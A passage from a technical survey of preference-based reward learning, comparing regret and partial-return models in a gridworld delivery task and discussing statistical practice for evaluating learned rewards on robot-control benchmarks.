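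All three reward functions predict the same choices between segments of equal length. Some maps tolerate only much smaller errors than this. Shuttling between two neighbouring coins has a true reward of 0, so without discounting, adding any positive constant $c$ to the reward at each step makes the total from shuttling grow without limit. With the discount factor of 0.999, shuttling forever is worth about $1000c$, so an error of 0.05 makes it worth about 50, which is more than a delivery worth 40.

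The regret model does not have this problem, because the constant changes which moves are optimal and so changes the regrets. A van beside the destination that delivers on its next move has a true regret of 0. If the reward is too high by 2, delivering earns 52 while driving forever is worth about 1,000, so the same move has a regret of about 948. The observed preferences for delivering would be almost impossible under that reward function, so minimizing the loss would rule it out.

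Other researchers have noticed that the constant is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the learned reward, while others squashed it into a fixed range or penalised large weights. Many experimenters also force every episode to last equally long. Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods do not discuss what the methods assume about the right behaviour. The objection seems fair, because each method selects a constant, and in a task of variable length the constant determines whether finishing is good.

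### Segments that end early

As the previous section described, Knox and colleagues' repair is to set the reward after an episode ends to 0 and to include segments that end early. Only pairs whose segments have different numbers of real moves carry information about $c$.

On large maps, few pairs of random segments differ in their number of real moves. On the empty 15-by-10 grid, a segment ends on its first or second move only about 1.2% of the time, so a dataset of 100 pairs would have two or three that differ, and a dataset of 3,000 would have about 70. This probably explains part of why the partial return model needs so much data.

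To measure the effect of early-ending segments, Knox and colleagues repeated the 100-task experiment without them. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model and each kind of dataset on 30 tasks, then replaced those tasks with new ones, so poor tuning should not explain the result. The regret model did about as well without these segments as with them, but the partial return model did much worse.

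In a simulation, the assumption that time after the end is worth 0 always holds, because the formula that generates the labels also uses it. People might not share it. If they valued each move's worth of free time after an episode at 10, their preferences between segments would be the same as those of someone who values free time at 0 and thinks every move is worth 10 less than it is. The learner would adopt the second interpretation, and the van in the example above would drive into the sheep. So the repair's success with simulated labels doesn't show that it is safe with human ones.

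### Longer segments

Short segments can hide whether a detour is worthwhile, even apart from the constant. Knox and colleagues prove this with a family of small tasks. In a simple version, the van can crash now for −10 or take a detour of two moves. If each move has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and crashing is better. Noiseless labels on single moves are the same in both cases, since −4 and −6 both beat −10. Segments of two moves would distinguish the two cases, but a detour of three moves could then cause the same problem. Noise helps here, unlike with the constant, because the frequency of contrary labels reveals how far apart the rewards are.

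Another drawback of single moves under partial return is that a learner can't infer an unknown discount factor from them. The score of a one-move segment is just one reward, so its label cannot depend on the discount factor.

Knox and colleagues varied segment length on 30 random tasks, using segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 moves. They expected a trade-off, because a label on a longer segment covers more events but makes it harder to work out which event was responsible. The partial return model did better with longer segments. The rank correlation between segment length and the share of tasks with near-optimal behaviour, which would be 1 if longer segments always did better, averaged 0.80 with noiseless labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. For the regret model it averaged 0.25 and 0.47, and the improvement was too small to see in the plots.

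With noiseless labels, the two models performed about equally once segments reached 20 moves, and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. This makes sense because a long random segment often runs to the end of the episode, so its partial return includes the outcome that a short segment leaves out. With noisy labels, the regret model generally did better, but the partial return model's results varied more and were occasionally slightly better. The 100-task experiment used segments of three moves, so its results probably overstate how much the choice of model would matter with much longer segments.

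### When outcomes depend on chance

In all the experiments so far, each move had one possible result. Knox and colleagues also built 5-by-5 maps with a safe ending worth 50 and one, two or seven risky endings. Entering a risky cell gives a high reward half the time and a low one otherwise. They tested four pairs of high and low rewards on ten tasks each, with 3,000 preferences per task. The last three columns show how many of the ten tasks had near-optimal behaviour.

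| Win / loss | Average payoff of the gamble | Better ending | Regret | Partial return, noiseless | Partial return, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | risky | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | almost equal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | safe | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret model succeeds everywhere because it compares the average values of decisions. The partial return model compares outcomes, so its success depends on whether the order of the outcomes identifies the right decision. It does with payoffs of 1 and −50, since the safe ending is better than even a win. With payoffs of 100 and −1, the two endings have nearly the same average value, so choosing the wrong one loses little. These two successes are therefore weak evidence for the partial return model.

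The other two settings matter most because they reproduce the gambling problem from the first section. The outcomes rank in the same order in both, so noiseless partial return labels on the same segments would be identical. Yet the van should gamble in one setting and play safe in the other. A learner that always gambled, or always played safe, would be right in one of them. The partial return learner failed in both, perhaps because it assigned about equal value to the two kinds of ending and sent the van to the nearer one.

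Noisy labels made partial return work with payoffs of 100 and −1,000 but not with 1,000 and −50. In theory noise reveals the sizes of rewards, but it can hardly have done so here, because comparisons between the endings were noiseless in practice. A win beats the safe ending by about 50, and at that gap the logistic formula gives a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$ that the label favours the worse ending. Knox and colleagues don't explain the improvement, which may be a side effect of noise in the comparisons between ordinary moves. It would be unwise to count on the same improvement in other tasks.

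### Learning from the other model's labels

In real applications, nobody knows which preference model people follow, so it matters how badly a learner does when it assumes the wrong one. Knox and colleagues tested this by labeling pairs with one model and learning from them with the other, again on 100 tasks. Each learner did best on labels from its own model, and the regret learner on regret labels did best of all. With mismatched labels, the partial return learner did better than the regret learner.

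A wrong assumption about how people choose thus seems to harm the regret learner more than the partial return learner. Knox and colleagues do not find this worrying, because in their view people do not choose by partial return. Even if they are right, people do not follow the regret formula exactly either, and the experiment tested only one kind of departure from it. Someone who does not know how people choose might prefer the partial return learner because a wrong assumption harms it less, at least if the dataset contains segments that end early.

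### Reading advantage as reward

Knox and colleagues returned to the more successful mismatch in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (final version published in 2024), asking why learners that assume partial return work so well if people actually choose by regret.

The partial return learner assigns a number $g(s,a)$ to each move so that the sums of $g$ over segments explain the labels. The experimenter calls $g$ a reward, but the name does not affect the fitting. If the labels come from regret, $g$ estimates the optimal advantage, $Q^*_r(s,a)-V^*_r(s)$, as the first section explained. On the four-cell road from the previous section, the exact advantage is 0 for a move towards the destination, −1 for a bump against the edge and −2 for a move back.

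The van can act greedily, taking the move with the highest $g$ in its current cell, or the experimenter can treat $g$ as a reward and plan with it. Both methods give optimal behaviour when $g$ is the exact advantage, whose highest value in every state is 0. Knox and colleagues confirmed on 90 very small grids that the methods also agree for a learned $g$, after shifting it so that its highest value in every state was 0.

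Without that shift, the arbitrary constant returns. It can't affect a greedy van, since it raises the score of every move in a cell equally, but a planner adds it up over the whole episode, which is the pitfall Knox and colleagues warn about. When every move has one possible result and there is no discounting, the advantages around a loop have the same total as the true rewards, because the loop starts and ends in the same state and the state values cancel. A shuttle between two coins therefore has a total advantage of 0, and even the slightest upward error makes that total positive.

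Knox and colleagues do not recommend shifting $g$ by hand, because the shift could change the optimal policies if the labels came from partial return. Instead, they again propose including what happens after an episode ends, with a reward of 0. On 30 random maps, this greatly improved planning on $g$, which had done badly, and hardly changed the greedy van's results. More preferences brought the highest value of $g$ in each state closer to 0, but it never reached 0. Planning remained worse than acting greedily, though they describe the remaining loss as not catastrophic.

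Reading the advantage as a reward even helps when the agent learns by trial and error. In 100 tasks, Knox and colleagues found that agents using the standard Q-learning method learned faster from $g$ than from the true reward. Under the true reward, an agent may have to drive many cells before it discovers that a move was good, whereas $g$ includes that information in the reward for the move itself. An agent trained on the true reward therefore does not always set the upper limit on performance, which matters for scores that use such an agent as the reference. Acting greedily on $g$ worked better still, without this training.

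To find out when planning goes wrong, Knox and colleagues looked at the most profitable loop under $g$. If its total is positive, the planner will never end the episode, which is harmful in a task that ought to end. If the total is negative, the planner will always end it, which is harmful where the best policy is to continue forever. They tested this on the 90 small grids, which have between 3 and 10 cells, in 1,080 runs with different numbers of preferences, segment lengths and kinds of label. Planning and acting greedily gave different returns in only 75 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal. (The table that sets out the predictions names the winning methods the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts the reasoning beside it.)

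The sign of that loop thus explains most of the failures on these tiny grids, but Knox and colleagues could not say what determines the sign. An experimenter who plans with $g$ can check a small map for profitable loops, but cannot predict from the labels whether the van will be biased towards finishing or against it. Knox and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that assuming partial return is safe, even with the repair in place.

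## How scores vary across tasks and seeds

A normalised return describes one policy, derived from one reward learned from one set of labels. The same experiment with a new map, new labels or a new random seed would give a different score. To judge whether success on 96 maps out of 100 is really better than success on 91, a reader needs to know how much the scores vary and what the experimenters changed between runs.

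### What each kind of repeat measures

Experimenters can repeat a run in several ways, and each way measures the effect of a different kind of luck.

| What changes | What the spread of scores shows | Role in the delivery world |
|---|---|---|
| The task | how much the result depends on the map and its rewards | 100 random maps for simulated preferences, one map for human ones |
| The segment pairs | luck in which comparisons the learner receives | random pairs for every map |
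| The label noise | luck in the answers to the same pairs | none when labels are noiseless |
| The partition | luck in which part of one dataset the learner receives | human preferences only |
| The initial weights | whether fitting twice to the same labels gives the same reward | small for partial return, possibly larger for regret |
| The training of the policy | whether learning by trial and error succeeds | none, because the planning is exact |

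When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the partial return model's loss is convex, so training reaches about the same solution from any initial weights. The regret model's loss is less regular, and Knox and colleagues saw it fall, spike and fall again during training.

One seed often controls several sources of randomness. If a new seed changes the label noise, the initial weights and the agent's exploration together, the spread across seeds reflects all three, and their effects can't be separated. The spread also excludes variation from anything held fixed, so twenty seeds on one map give no information about how scores would differ on another.

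The 100-task experiment has the opposite gap, because it counts each map only once for each model and dataset size. If a method succeeds on 91 maps, it might always fail on the other nine, or it might fail 9% of the time on every map. Running each map ten times with new labels would distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to someone who has only one map and can collect more labels.

Measuring a finished policy can also add noise when the task is too large for an exact calculation and the experimenter averages over test episodes instead. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, trained policies from human preferences on several simulated robot tasks, including one in which a hand turns a pen. Among the ten test episodes at a given point in training, the best scored 179 and the worst slightly below 0, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. They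 attribute most of the variation on this task to differences between episodes, presumably caused by the random start positions, rather than to the seeds.

### Ten reshufflings are not ten datasets

Human preferences are expensive to collect, so experimenters reuse them. Knox and colleagues had 1,812 usable preferences from 50 people, all for one map, and split them at random into equal partitions. Splitting them five ways gives five training sets of about 362 labels each, with no overlap. These sets are still not independent experiments, because each person's answers end up in several of them. A misunderstanding that many participants shared would affect all five, as would any peculiarity of the map.

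An experimenter who wants more runs can reshuffle the dataset and split it differently, but every reshuffle contains the same 1,812 labels. If each run trains on half of them, any two training sets share about 453 of their 906 labels. Training on all of them gives every run the same dataset in a different order.

When the scores from $R$ runs have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

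$$R_{\text{eff}}=\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. If a score depended on the labels in the way that a simple average does, $\rho$ would equal the fraction of labels that two training sets share. For halves that is 0.5, so ten reshufflings are worth 1.8 independent datasets. A thousand would be worth 2, which makes sense because the dataset contains only two halves. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, would be too small by a factor of about 2.3.

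These numbers are only a guide, because learned rewards don't depend on labels quite so simply. Reshuffling is still worth doing because it averages out the chance effects of a single split, but it cannot show what would happen with 50 other people.

### Summarising uneven scores

Normalised returns have a ceiling of 1 but can fall very far below 0, which makes them awkward to average. Suppose a method gets the following scores on eight maps:

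0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.60, −12

Six of the eight vans are near-optimal and a seventh does much better than random, but the eighth scores −12. This brings the mean down to −0.70, which suggests a method worse than random driving. A score of −12 is plausible, because one reward that Knox and colleagues learned from human preferences scored −12.7.

The table summarises these eight scores and two altered sets. The first altered set replaces the −12 with 0.5. The second keeps the −12 and also changes the 0.93 and the 0.60 to −12. The interquartile mean is the average of the scores left after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. Clipping replaces every score below −1 with −1.

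| Summary | No disaster | One score of −12 | Three scores of −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | −0.70 | −3.89 |
| Mean after clipping | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | −2.28 |
| Share above 0.9 | 75% | 75% | 63% |

The median is the same in all three columns, even though the van fails disastrously on three of the eight maps in the last column. Two disasters don't affect the interquartile mean, but a third does. Scores of 0.5 and −12 have the same effect on the share of scores above 0.9. Every disaster lowers the mean, though the discount factor largely determines by how much.

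A performance profile avoids choosing one number. It is a curve that gives, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that score above $\tau$. For the eight scores in the list, it stands at 88% for a threshold of 0, at 75% for 0.9 and at 38% for 0.96. Knox and colleagues plot two points of this curve, at 0 and at 0.9. The profile also contains the clipped mean, which is the area under the curve between −1 and 1, less 1:

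$$\text{clipped mean}=-1+\int_{-1}^{1}P(\text{score}>\tau)\,d\tau$$

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers were ranking algorithms by averages over a handful of runs without stating how uncertain those averages were. They recommended interquartile means, performance profiles, and an interval around every summary, and their paper has strongly influenced current practice in deep reinforcement learning. The interval is calculated with a stratified bootstrap, which randomly draws runs from each task separately, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. This is done thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because the tasks stay the same, the interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for the choice of tasks.

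The interquartile mean works well for comparing algorithms on a benchmark, where one unusual run should not determine the ranking. It is less suitable for supporting a claim of near-optimal behaviour, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. A method that leaves the van circling forever on every fifth map could still have an interquartile mean close to 1, even though a buyer would most want to know about that failure.

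### Why Knox and colleagues clip before testing

Knox and colleagues compare the regret and partial return models using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two models' scores on each map and ranks these differences by size, ignoring their sign. It then adds up the ranks separately for the maps where the regret model did better and those where it did worse. If neither model were better overall, the two sums should be about equal. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of sums at least as unequal as those observed.

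Clipping is needed even though ranks already limit the influence of an extreme score. Suppose neither van ever finishes on some map, and the regret van scores −6 while the partial return van scores −62. Without clipping, the difference of 56 would get one of the highest ranks, although both vans are useless. On another map the regret van might score 0.2 and the partial return van 0.99. This difference matters, but at 0.79 it would get a much lower rank.

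Before the test, Knox and colleagues therefore replace every score below −1 with −1. The first map then becomes a tie, and the second keeps its full difference. They do this because every score below 0 is worse than random, so the gap between −1 and −1,000 matters little compared with the gap between 0 and 1. The exact limit is a matter of judgement. Clipping at 0 would fit the same reasoning and would treat all vans that do worse than random as equally bad.

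### Two tests that ask different questions

The counts of near-optimal maps, for which Knox and colleagues do not state the label noise, allow a simpler test. Maps on which both models succeeded, or both failed, don't help to decide which model succeeds more often. At 3,000 preferences, that leaves 11 maps, of which the regret model won 8 and the partial return model 3. If each were equally likely to win a map, this would be like tossing 11 coins. Of the $2^{11}=2048$ possible results, 232 have 8 or more heads, so a split at least this uneven in either direction has a probability of

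$$p=2\times\frac{232}{2048}\approx0.23$$

This is the exact sign test. At 300 preferences the split is 14 to 3, and the same calculation gives 0.013.

| Preferences | Only regret / only partial return | Sign test | Wilcoxon, noiseless | Wilcoxon, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 / 10 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 26 / 12 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 17 / 7 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 18 / 8 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
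| 300 | 14 / 3 | 0.013 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 8 / 3 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3,000 | 8 / 3 | 0.23 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At the 0.05 level, the regret model is significantly better by the Wilcoxon test at every size except the smallest, but by the sign test only at 10 and 300 preferences. These results are compatible because the sign test compares only how many maps each model gets over the 0.9 threshold. The Wilcoxon test measures whether one model tends to have the higher return, so a map with scores of 0.99 and 0.93 counts even though both vans are near-optimal. With 3,000 noiseless preferences, the published rank sum and p-value fit a Wilcoxon test on about 50 maps, which suggests that the models tied exactly on the other half. Those 50 or so maps contain far more information than the 11 that count in the sign test.

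With 3,000 preferences, there is strong evidence that the regret model leads to better driving on average over such maps, but only weak evidence that it is near-optimal more often. The second result matters more to someone who only needs a van that scores above 0.9.

Neither p-value measures the size of the advantage. A rough 95% interval for the lead in near-optimal maps runs from 3 to 19 percentage points at 300 preferences, and from −1 to 11 at 3,000. So the data at 3,000 preferences are compatible with both no lead and quite a useful one.

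### Tests that count the same evidence twice

Both tests assume that the pairs of scores are independent. This is reasonable for 100 separately generated maps, but less so for the comparison by Rajaram and colleagues, whose 24 pairs come from only six tasks. Their method, SARA, rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred segments as a group. They tested it against three rivals on each task, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the human labels flipped, and ran a Wilcoxon test for each rival on the 24 pairs of mean scores. All three p-values were below 0.01.

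The four noise levels of a task share the same robot, recorded behaviour and most of their labels, so if SARA suits a task, it will probably outperform the other methods there at several noise levels. Averaging over the noise levels leaves one difference per task, and an exact Wilcoxon test on those six differences gives p-values of 0.06 against two of the other methods and 0.03 against the third. SARA may well be better, since its average is higher than each other method's on at least five of the six tasks. But six pairs cannot produce a p-value below 0.03 in this test, so six tasks cannot support a claim of $p<0.01$.

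Knox and colleagues also compared the regret and partial return models on the partitions of their human preferences, and those tests have the same limit. With five partitions, the regret model scored higher on all five, and Knox and colleagues report a p-value of 0.043. That figure matches an approximation meant for larger samples. The exact value is $2/2^5=0.0625$, so no result from five partitions could have reached 0.05. Their test with 20 partitions has a p-value of 0.007 and depends much less on the approximation. However, the tests with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 partitions all reuse the same 1,812 labels, so they are not independent evidence.

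### An interval for a success rate

The partial return model was near-optimal on 91 of 100 maps with 3,000 preferences. Another 100 maps from the same generator would probably give a slightly different count. For $n$ maps and an observed success rate $\hat p$, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate over all the maps that the generator could produce:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96\text{ for }95\%$$

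The interval is about 84% to 95% for 91 of 100 maps, and 90% to 98% for the regret model's 96. Both models were tested on the same maps, so a comparison should use the maps on which their results differed, as the sign test does. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the models are equally good.

With few runs, the interval is very wide. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, five out of five with 57%, and three out of three with 44%.

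### How many seeds are enough

Exact planning in the delivery world removes the chance variation that comes from training a policy, which is large in deep reinforcement learning. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *CRAX* on eight simulated robot tasks, in which an agent has to earn reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit. They trained eight algorithms on every task with 20 seeds each, then calculated how wide the 95% interval around the mean final score would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that.

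Standard statistics predicts a curve of this shape. The textbook confidence interval extends 9 standard deviations on either side of the mean for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. The interval for two runs is so wide mainly because two runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation.

The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the interval had narrowed to about 5% on the two easiest tasks but was still about 30% on the three hardest, where some runs never learned anything useful. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore poor evidence that scores on a task are stable.

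These agents trained on a reward function that Tomilin and colleagues supplied. Agents trained on a learned reward are subject to the same random variation, plus variation from the labels and from fitting the reward. Five seeds look adequate in these measurements, so preference learning needs at least five.

In some tasks a run either solves the problem or achieves almost nothing, so the mean doesn't describe any of the runs. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of standard learning algorithms and tested the resulting programs with three seeds. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it, one program's returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The mean of 965 is 141 times the original algorithm's, but the program solved the task with only one of the three seeds. Li and colleagues warn against reading this as a stable improvement.

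They ran ten seeds on another task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, because its outcomes fell into two groups in the same way. The new program reached the goal on 8 seeds and the original algorithm on none. Even with ten seeds, the 95% interval for the new program's success rate runs from 49% to 94%. Three seeds would be much less reliable, because a method that works on 70% of seeds would succeed on all three about a third of the time.

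Eight seeds can still give odd results when the runs vary a lot. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, Rajaram and colleagues found that a rival method's mean score rose from 74 to 86 when they flipped 10% of its labels, and fell to 50 when they flipped 20%. The rise is probably luck, since wrong labels presumably do not help and the standard deviation with the original labels was 21. On a second dataset for the same robot, agents trained on the true reward averaged 81 with a standard deviation of 44. If that is the standard deviation across seeds, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 44 to 118. This uncertainty carries over to any score that uses these agents as its upper anchor.

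An interval computed across seeds, even 20 of them, doesn't show how much scores depend on settings that are the same in every run. Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. On one task, this raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81 and put them ahead of an algorithm that had outscored them.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

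A training program usually saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, as it runs, and the experimenter measures the true return of each. Reporting the best checkpoint of each seed makes the scores too high. Suppose a policy's real score stays at 0.85 throughout training, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of ten such measurements is 0.927, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the real score and high enough for the policy to be wrongly counted as near-optimal.

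The inflation from picking the best checkpoint grows with the noise in the scores and the number of checkpoints. In the pen task, single-episode scores ranged from about 0 to 179. If their standard deviation is 60, an average over ten episodes has a standard deviation of 19, and picking the best of ten checkpoints adds about 29 points. Averaging over more seeds won't remove this error, because it raises every seed's score.

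Choosing a checkpoint by its true return is also a problem for learned rewards because it uses the true reward, which the learner is not supposed to have. Even if the policy was better halfway through training, a person with only preference labels would not have known when to stop.

Experimenters can avoid both problems by fixing the rule in advance. Tomilin and colleagues score the final policy, averaged over 128 test episodes. Knox and colleagues keep the reward function from the training round with the lowest loss, but that loss depends only on the labels. Li and colleagues had to pick the best of many candidate programs, which inflates scores in the same way, so they measured the winners again and reported the new results. Measuring again removes the inflation that comes from noise, but it doesn't justify using the true reward to make the choice.

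### What to report with a claim of near-optimal behaviour

A score threshold means little without the two returns that anchor its scale. When Li and colleagues scored the task of driving a car out of a valley, the worst possible return was 0.908 on their scale, so a car that never left the valley would have passed a threshold of 0.9. They noticed this and instead reported how many seeds reached the goal.

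An evaluation should also report the number of tasks and how the experimenter chose them, the number of separately collected datasets, the number of seeds, and which sources of randomness each seed controlled. It should give an interval for the success rate and show the failures' scores or a performance profile. A test of whether one method beats another should use paired scores from the same tasks and count each independent task or dataset once. The evaluation should also state the rule for choosing the final policy and whether that rule used the true reward.

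The result for the partial return model with 3,000 simulated preferences would then be reported as near-optimal on 91 of 100 randomly generated maps (95% interval 84% to 95%), with exact planning on the learned reward. The published counts omit both the label noise and how badly the van did on the other nine maps, where it might have scored 0.85 or never finished.

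## Robot-control and game benchmarks

Knox and colleagues' exact planning works on a grid with at most 150 cells. A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, and an Atari game has far more possible screens than a program could list, so nobody can compute an optimal policy for either. Experimenters therefore use an agent trained on the true reward as the upper reference.

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is this reference agent, the policy regret of the agent trained on $\hat r$ splits into two parts:

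$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi_{\hat r})=\underbrace{J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{shortfall of training}}+\underbrace{J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_r(\pi_{\hat r})}_{\text{measured gap}}$$

The score reflects only the measured gap, so it describes a learned reward in combination with a training algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues introduced this standard to deep reinforcement learning from preferences in 2017. On eight simulated robot tasks, they compared an agent that learned from 700 human answers with agents that learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated answers, and with an agent trained on the true reward. On some tasks, the agent that learned from human answers did better than the one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this was because people had rewarded useful steps on the way to the goal.

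They also modified the robot tasks to remove information about the goal from the environment itself. For instance, if an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, an agent might learn to stay upright without any useful reward. Several popular benchmarks still contain such clues, which can make a learned reward look much better than it is.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Early experiments with simulated preferences mostly used perfect labels. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which each depart from perfect answers in one way.

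| Teacher | How it labels a pair of segments |
|---|---|
| Oracle | prefers the higher partial return |
| Stochastic | draws the answer from the logistic formula |
| Mistake | reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | gives no answer if both partial returns are low |
| Equal | gives a tie if the partial returns are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of the segment |

The myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a segment of 50 steps, the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last.

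The threshold for a tie changes during training. *RIME* (2024), which reuses these teachers to test a method for filtering out wrong labels, gives the formula

$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}}$$

where $H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the current agent's average return. If the agent earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average segment of 50 steps earns 25, and the teacher calls two segments equal if they differ by less than 2.5. As the agent improves, the teacher overlooks larger differences.

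The benchmark has four tasks. In two of them a simulated robot learns to walk, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues score the walking tasks by dividing the agent's true return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. They do not subtract a random baseline, so an agent that has learned nothing can score above zero. They score the robot-arm tasks by the share of successful attempts.

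Two learning methods, tested with ten runs each, did fairly well with correct labels, including those of the skip and equal teachers, but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers even led to better results than the oracle, perhaps because forcing the oracle to choose between two nearly equal segments exaggerates a tiny difference.

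The learner does poorly with the stochastic teacher, even though its preference model is exactly the formula that teacher uses, because the labels carry too little information. When the partial returns of two segments differ by 1, the teacher labels them correctly only 73% of the time, and when they differ by 0.1, 52% of the time. The learner does better with the oracle, whose labels contain no noise, although its preference model wrongly assumes noise.

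*B-Pref* tests how well a method performs when someone who chooses by partial return gives faulty answers. All six teachers judge segments only by the rewards in them, so the benchmark cannot show what happens when people judge by regret.

### Mistakes that depend on the segments

The mistake teacher is equally likely to mislabel easy and hard pairs. People probably make more mistakes when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) therefore simulated labels whose chance of being wrong depends on the pair.

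They constructed eight kinds of such noise. One makes errors more likely when the recorded states and actions of two segments are close together. Another, margin noise, reverses the labels of the pairs whose partial returns are most similar under the current reward model. Others use the size of the robot's joint forces, or combine two of these criteria. They then trained agents with the *RIME* method on three simulated robots, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong and five runs per setting.

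The table gives the mean true return on one of them, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah.

| Which labels are wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar segments | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Similar predicted return (margin noise) | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Both kinds of similarity | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

With 40% margin noise the robot learns almost nothing, but with the same number of random errors it still reaches a return of 309. Random errors probably do less harm because about 60% of the labels in any large group of similar pairs are still right, so the errors partly cancel. Margin noise makes every label wrong among the closest 40% of pairs, which leaves no correct majority there to learn from.

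These errors are also hard to filter out. *RIME* treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction, but for a close pair the model predicts a probability near 0.5, so neither label would strongly contradict it.

The results across all three robots are less clear. Li, Kethireddy and Das report that with 10% of labels wrong, their noise did more harm than random noise in 20 of 24 cases (83%). In the same table, the count is 11 of 24 with 20% of labels wrong, 18 with 30% and 16 with 40%. For each robot and noise level, all eight kinds of noise are compared with the same random-noise result, so a lucky set of five random-noise runs would make all eight look worse by comparison. For the four-legged robot, the random-noise result at 10% was 575 with a standard deviation of 270.

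They also found that *RIME* was often not the best of four methods, even though the other three have no filter for wrong labels. It came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on a two-legged walker and 44% on the four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so *RIME* did worse than chance on HalfCheetah and better than chance on the other two.

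In a smaller test, Li, Kethireddy and Das used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as teachers. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, but the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's errors concerned nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. With a larger model that made 7% errors, however, the agent did worse than with random errors (−158 against −22). The larger models had only one run each, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

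### Training on a reward without information

In all these experiments, a high score is supposed to show that the learned reward contains useful information about the task. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by removing the information. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains only on recorded behaviour. Each recorded step includes a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

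They trained one agent on the true rewards, another with every reward replaced by the dataset's average reward, and a third with every reward replaced by zero. The last two rewards are the same for good and bad behaviour. If an agent does as well with them as with the true rewards, a high score on that dataset is not evidence that a learned reward is good.

To measure how much the true reward matters, Shin and colleagues calculate a degradation percentage:

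$$100\times\frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}}-\max(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}}),\;0\big)}{J_{\text{true}}-\min(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}})}$$

The first three returns belong to the three trained agents, and $J_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a random policy, which counts as one of the trivial alternatives. In the dataset maze2d-umaze, a ball has to reach a target in a small maze. The true reward leads to a return of 104.4, the average reward to 56.5, the zero reward to 55.0 and random behaviour to 49.5. The degradation is

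$$100\times\frac{104.4-56.5}{104.4-49.5}=100\times\frac{47.9}{54.9}\approx87\%$$

so the agent loses most of its advantage over random behaviour when it trains without reward information. In hopper-medium, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the recordings come from a moderately good policy. Here the true reward leads to 1,152.1 and the average reward to 1,192.8. The difference in the numerator would be −40.7, which the formula replaces by 0, so the degradation is 0%.

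| Dataset | True reward | Average | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
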